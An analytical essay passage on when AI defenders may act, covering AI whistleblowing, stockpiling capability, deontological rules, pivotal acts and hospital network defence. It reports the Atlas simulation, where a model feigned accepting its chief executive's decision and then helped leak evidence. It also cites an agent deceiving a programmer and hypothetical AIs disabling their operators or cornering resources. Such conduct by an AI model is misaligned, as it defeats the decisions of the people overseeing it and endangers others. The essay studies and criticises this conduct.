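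A more recent simulation shows what it could miss. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant called Atlas at a fictional version of Anthropic, with instructions to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found conflicting results in a safety test of a model the company was about to release, and wrote to a simulated Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He answered that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed.

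Atlas replied that it respected his decision. It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee, Jenny, encouraged her to take it outside the company and helped her leak it. SnitchBench would not count any of this unless someone contacted a government agency or a journalist directly.

Some of this conduct looks reasonable by the standards for human defenders. Atlas raised the problem inside the company first, and leaking a document is much milder than violence. But Atlas told Amodei that the decision was his and then worked to defeat that decision, which took away his chance to respond or to stop Atlas. It also put Jenny at risk of losing her job, a risk Atlas did not face. Anthropic called the behavior "clear misaligned behaviour that should be studied further and mitigated".

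Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, told the Bureau that it was an example of AI out of control, even if the motives were ethical. He also asked who would be accountable, since nobody had told the model to leak anything and Jenny had acted largely on what it gave her. This is close to the gap Eggert worries about. Here, though, some of the responsibility would fall on the people who told an AI agent to do the right thing even when it was hard and gave it access to the staff's messages.

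Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular result, and that Anthropic has an incentive to present AI as dangerous. The instruction to do the right thing also makes this result less surprising. The simulation shows that a model can override a direct decision by the person in charge, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary workplace or whether newer models would do the same.

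An AI agent may also lack the loyalty that restrains human whistleblowers. *Mind the Gap*, a study of how language models handle the choice between reporting wrongdoing and protecting people close to them, notes that people's decisions depend heavily on their relationships. Loyalty protects many guilty colleagues, but it also makes people hesitate to ruin someone's life over a suspicion.

Some people would rather authorize reporting in advance than try to prevent it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI systems doing other work inside AI companies should report potential misconduct they come across, such as theft or breaches of a safety framework, whether by a person or another AI system. They could report it internally or externally. If a company agreed to this, an agent that used the approved channel would be doing its job rather than overruling its employer. The agent could still be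 wrong about what it had seen, so someone with access to more than its files would need to check each report before acting on it.

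## How much capability may an AI defender build in advance?

An AI that protects people can do little on the day of an attack unless it already has information, access and computing power. This suggests an argument for building up its defensive capacity well beforehand:

1. An AI may defend victims of unjust attacks.
2. Whoever may pursue an end may acquire the means to it.
3. Greater capability lets a defender act earlier and more gently.
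4. Therefore, an AI may accumulate capability now, before anyone attacks.

The first premise is true within limits. People can authorize an AI to protect them, and much of that protection, such as blocking a fraudulent payment, violates nobody's rights. Developers currently forbid their models to intervene much beyond that. But suppose an AI has good judgment and authorization from the people it protects.

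The second premise is false as stated. The surgeon in Transplant may try to save her five patients, but not by killing someone for the organs. Thomas Hobbes accepted something like this premise in the seventeenth century. He argued that a right to preserve oneself would be useless without a right to the necessary means, and that in a state of nature each person judges what is necessary. He concluded that everyone there has a right to everything and that they would be at war. Two AI defenders protecting different people could likewise each claim a right to the same computers.

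A weaker premise is true. Someone who may pursue an end may acquire the means to it if she wrongs nobody by acquiring or keeping them. For example, someone who may put out a fire may buy an extinguisher, but she may not take her neighbor's.

The third premise is true of some capabilities. Better information and more precise tools make gentler defense possible, and if Schwartz is right that necessity applies before an attack begins, a defender may even have a duty to acquire them. But acting earlier usually means acting on weaker evidence, with a greater risk of error. A guard can take that risk if he is able to suspend a single account, but not if his only option is to shut down the whole building, however powerful he is.

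### Costs before anyone attacks

Once an attack begins, a defender can direct much of the harm at someone who is liable to it. Before then, the burdens of building capability normally fall on people who are not liable to bear them. Some of these people can consent. A company can pay for its own AI guard's computers, and its employees can agree to monitoring. If the AI instead takes computing power from strangers or reads their messages, it needs a lesser-evil justification.

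That justification is hard to give when the attack may never come. Suppose an attack that would kill 100 people has a 2 percent chance of happening, and capability acquired now would certainly stop it. The capability saves two lives in expectation. At the five-to-one ratio in Trolley, the AI could impose at most 0.4 expected deaths on other people to get it. If the attack were certain, the limit would be 20.

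The possibility of attack also sets no limit on how much capability an AI may build, because someone can always imagine an attack that it could not stop.

Other defenders may already stop most attacks. If a company's security staff stop 90 percent of attacks and an AI working alone would stop 95 percent, the two together stop 99.5 percent, assuming their failures are independent. The AI therefore adds 9.5 percentage points rather than 95, and this smaller benefit has to outweigh the drawbacks of building it.

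The most serious problem is that capability acquired for defense can serve other purposes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why advanced AI is likely to be fatal, points out that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI that can find a flaw in a hospital's software to repair it can probably find one in a bank's software to steal money. Thieves might copy the AI, a new owner might change its instructions, or the AI might misjudge what its task requires.

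Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in an unusually permissive test of hacking skills, one of Anthropic's agents invented false identities and tried to trick a real programmer into accepting harmful code. No known harm resulted. The problem may get harder as systems improve. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment here means making an AI reliably pursue what people want it to.

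The risk of misuse does set a limit. Suppose an AI's clients face an 8 percent chance of a disastrous attack, and each doubling of the AI's capability halves that chance but adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of an equally disastrous misuse. The first doubling removes 4 points of risk and the second removes 2, so both reduce the total. The third removes only 1, so it increases the total. If the misuse would harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk, even the first doubling, at 4 points to 1.5, falls short of the five-to-one ratio.

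### Would strict moral rules make it safe?

Designers might try to prevent misuse by giving the AI strict moral rules. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that this may fail even if the AI follows its rules perfectly. Deontology is a family of moral theories in which duties and permissions don't depend mainly on how good the consequences are. It seems safe for an AI because it gives so much weight to not harming people.

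Many deontologists think the reasons against harming someone are much stronger, though not infinitely stronger, than the reasons for providing a corresponding benefit. D'Alessandro explains that this asymmetry can imply that having children is wrong. Every new person will experience both pain and pleasure. If causing the pain is a harm, causing the pleasure is a benefit, and benefits must far outweigh harms, then creating most people may be wrong. For example, if the required ratio were ten to one, it would be wrong to create someone whose life had three times as much pleasure as pain.

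An AI that accepted this might simply refuse to help create people. Most deontologists treat moral rules as agent-relative, meaning that each agent must follow the rules herself, not minimize how often everyone breaks them. Such an AI could not kill people to stop them from having children. But D'Alessandro finds that several versions of deontology still leave room for dangerous acts:

| Principle | What it might still permit |
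|---|---|
| Minimize the wrongs you yourself will commit over time | Killing or disabling people now, if they would otherwise use the AI to commit many more wrongs |
| Minimize your future wrongs without committing any in the process | Anything the AI doesn't consider wrong, possibly including nonlethal sterilization |
| Follow the rules, and prefer that others follow them too | Persuading a few powerful leaders, or buying up vital resources |
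| Never impose serious harm without consent | Any of these acts, depending on how the AI counts violations and which objections it considers reasonable |
| Treat many deaths as no worse than one | Choosing between a small disaster and extinction by lottery |

An AI might expect people to use it to help create 10^23 new beings. Under the first principle, disabling ten billion people to prevent this would then be an easy choice. Under the last principle, the AI might give each option a chance proportional to the number of people that option saves. If it had to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population, it would then choose extinction one time in three.

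The third principle matters most for the argument for building capability in advance. In a footnote, D'Alessandro imagines an AI that permissibly acquires a large share of the resources civilization depends on, then refuses to sell them at affordable prices. Together, the AI's purchases leave everyone dependent on it, even if none of them violates anyone's rights.

An argument similar to the one in the example about having children could apply to attacks. An AI might expect an aggressor to seize it and use it to kill people. If it tried to minimize its own future wrongs, it might disable anyone who seemed likely to take control of it, including its legitimate operators.

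The best reply is that deontologists should reject the first principle. A person the AI kills today has the same complaint whether the AI is trying to prevent its own later wrongs or someone else's. If people later order the AI to do wrong, it can refuse. D'Alessandro notes that several philosophers defend the first principle, but designers don't have to adopt it.

The step from the asymmetry to a ban on having children is also doubtful. D'Alessandro endorses Unruh's view that when an act doesn't increase anyone's prior risk of harm, the reasons against doing harm are no stronger than those against allowing it. He uses this to answer a related argument, that people should do almost nothing because nearly everything they do affects who will later exist and suffer. If the asymmetry between harms and benefits is limited in a similar way, having children may be permissible, since a child who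 would otherwise never exist has no prior risk to increase.

This reply answers the argument for killing people but not the worry about persuasion and purchases, which normally wrong nobody. To address that worry, the rules would have to limit how much power the AI holds as well as how it acquires and uses that power.

D'Alessandro doubts that designers can make any moral theory safe just by adding absolute bans on harm. A ban on every act that might cause serious harm would forbid almost everything. A ban on acts above some level of risk would not settle which of two forbidden acts is worse. Limiting an AI's computing power or access avoids some of this difficulty, because people can check the limit without predicting the effects of everything the AI does.

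They would also have less need to trust the AI's morality. That trust is justified only if the rules are right, training instilled them, the AI applies them correctly, and it approximates them well when it can't apply them directly. If each condition has an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 66 percent.

### The pivotal act

Some people think one AI must become extremely powerful to protect everyone from other AIs. A "pivotal act" here means a single drastic step that stops others from building dangerous AI.

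Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that about two years after the leading developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to build one too. If the leader builds only a weak, safe AI, that won't stop the others, so he concluded that someone must use a powerful AI to stop them. He thought no act could be both strong enough to work and weak enough to be safe. His usual example of a strong enough act was burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He said he didn't advocate this and used it only to indicate how much power would be needed. He also thought developers were not on course to build an AI they could trust with such a task.

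Proportionality alone does not rule out a pivotal act, because even a 10 percent chance of human extinction amounts to about 800 million expected deaths. It is harder to tell whether the act would make extinction less likely. Suppose it would halve the danger from other developers but has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Attempting it then reduces the total risk only if the original danger is above one in three. It would raise a 10 percent risk to 24 percent, but lower a 90 percent risk to 56 percent.

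In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, could cause extinction. He also agrees that if the first AGI is safe and other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first developer must stop the others itself. It could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and they could then help regulate the technology.

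Critch also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act is harmful. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear for their property and safety and try to finish first, which is another case of the security dilemma. The developer's own staff will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop them. Critch wants humanity to have the means to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers planning to build those means.

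One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, since most governments didn't share the concern. This is a fair criticism of relying on outsiders, but Critch's point about fear still applies, because a lab that attacks its rivals when governments are too slow will frighten those governments as well as its rivals.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published two months later, Critch proposed that many states and companies each carry out part of the change. For example, they could make the internet more secure and install devices that would disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Dividing the work gives more people a chance to stop a mistake, but it doesn't mean that the people whose computers the devices could destroy have consented.

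Another participant in the discussion of Critch's second essay objected to stigmatizing the whole idea of pivotal acts, because refusing to act may keep a careful developer from causing a disaster while making it more likely that someone else will. The participant suggested a less destructive act, using AI to build fast computer emulations of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers could then watch the world's AI projects and intervene narrowly. A critic put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at only 2 to 5 percent, and thought much of the disagreement came from different estimates of how likely disaster was without one.

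The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since proposed giving governments the job of stopping dangerous projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and put large clusters of AI chips under inspection. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount. Under the agreement, existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train a more powerful AI defender at that scale.

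As a last resort, states could sabotage or attack facilities that were developing superintelligence. A related draft, *Article XII* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires credible evidence and limits force to what is necessary and proportionate. States could not use force as a pretext for taking territory and would have to stop once the threat had ended. These limits are sensible, but the draft describes such force as pre-emptive self-defense, when much of it would be preventive, because a project might be far from producing anything dangerous. The draft would also permit force against countries that never joined. Since those countries have not accepted this risk as signatories have, force against them has to be justified by their liability or as the lesser evil.

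Interest in a collective solution has grown. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends a verified slowdown by the United States and China. As in arms races, the main obstacle is fear of falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers worry that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

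*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) opposes ceding more control to a "good" AI, but it also opposes reducing competition among AI providers or restricting advanced AI to a few. It favors narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. Its author would presumably object to parts of MIRI's agreement as well as to a pivotal act.

A pivotal act is unnecessary if a workable agreement is available. Without one, a developer has a stronger case for acting alone, but it still has to show that its act would be less dangerous than what it prevents. The developer would be judging its own system, with a strong interest in the answer.

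### A hospital's network

The limits are easier to see in a smaller case. Suppose an AI guards a hospital's computers against criminals who could lock patient records or switch off equipment. It considers five steps, each more intrusive than the last:

| Step | Liability | Necessity | Proportionality | Consent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the hospital's network better | Nobody need be liable | Collect no more than the task requires | Some loss of privacy | The hospital's, with notice to staff and patients | A general risk of attack |
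| Strengthen its barriers | Nobody need be liable | Prefer barriers that disrupt less | Must not endanger urgent care | The hospital's | Known weaknesses |
| Cut off an attacker | The attacker is liable | Block only the harmful connections | Usually a small, reversible loss | The hospital's | Signs of an attack under way |
| Disable machines outside the network | Many owners are innocent | Blocking and calling for help must be inadequate | The good must far exceed the harm to innocent people | The owners have not agreed | Strong evidence about each machine |
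| Take standing control of other networks | Nobody is liable yet | Other defenders may suffice | A lasting loss for an uncertain benefit | Every owner's | Only forecasts |

The AI may take the first two steps before any attack, because the hospital can authorize changes to its own system. The AI also has good reason to start early, since Scher and colleagues expect a period when AI can attack critical networks that defenders have not yet secured.

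A barrier can still do more harm than it prevents. Suppose a barrier at a hospital would eliminate a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that would kill ten patients, saving an average of 0.1 lives a year. If it also delayed urgent access to records 50,000 times a year, and one delay in 100,000 was fatal, it would cause an average of 0.5 deaths a year. The hospital should choose another barrier or let doctors override this one.

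An AI defending a hospital's network may cut off a suspected attacker on fairly weak evidence, because nobody has a right to break into the network and the AI can restore a connection it blocked by mistake. It needs better evidence if the connection might belong to a clinic sending urgent test results. In that case, it could block the suspicious traffic while a person telephones the clinic.

The hospital's authority does not extend to the fourth step. If the machine belongs to the attacker, disabling it may be justified defense. But criminals often work through hijacked computers, whose owners have usually done no more to cause the danger than Falling Person. Disabling such a computer needs a lesser-evil justification, and someone owes its owner compensation.

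Suppose 200 hijacked machines are attacking the hospital. Each has a 1 percent chance of running medical equipment, and shutting down such equipment has a 10 percent chance of killing someone. Disabling all 200 would cause 0.2 expected deaths. If it saved 0.5 expected lives, the ratio of lives saved to deaths caused would be only 2.5 to one. But if the AI could identify the 20 machines doing most of the damage, disabling just those might save 0.4 expected lives and cause 0.02 expected deaths, a ratio of 20 to one.

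The AI may therefore disable selected outside machines only in an emergency, when blocking them has failed and nobody can reach their owners, internet providers or the police in time. It should ask a responsible person first if it can. This permission ends when the attack ends. If the AI kept its access to those machines in case of another attack, it would be taking the fifth step.

The AI may not take control of networks without their owners' consent. It would be taking control from people who have done nothing wrong, to stop attacks that may never come and that the owners or others might stop anyway. Being able to protect the networks better than the owners can does not give the AI authority over them, just as superior strength did not give authority to Nozick's protection agency.

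Consent can change this. If forty hospitals agree to share the AI, it may defend all of them as long as each can withdraw. Suppose a forty-first hospital refuses to join, and criminals regularly use its badly protected network to reach the others. The forty may block connections from that network if this doesn't endanger the hospital's patients, but their AI may not take over its computers. If blocking connections isn't enough, they can ask the government to set security standards for every hospital.

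Even an AI with everyone's consent should be easy to switch off. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* discusses the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require larger AI companies to be able to shut down a model, or customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis. He supports the requirement but notes that a company could afford to pay the maximum fine, about $20 million a day, rather than stop serving its model. The hospitals should also keep some other defenses to protect their patients while the AI is off.
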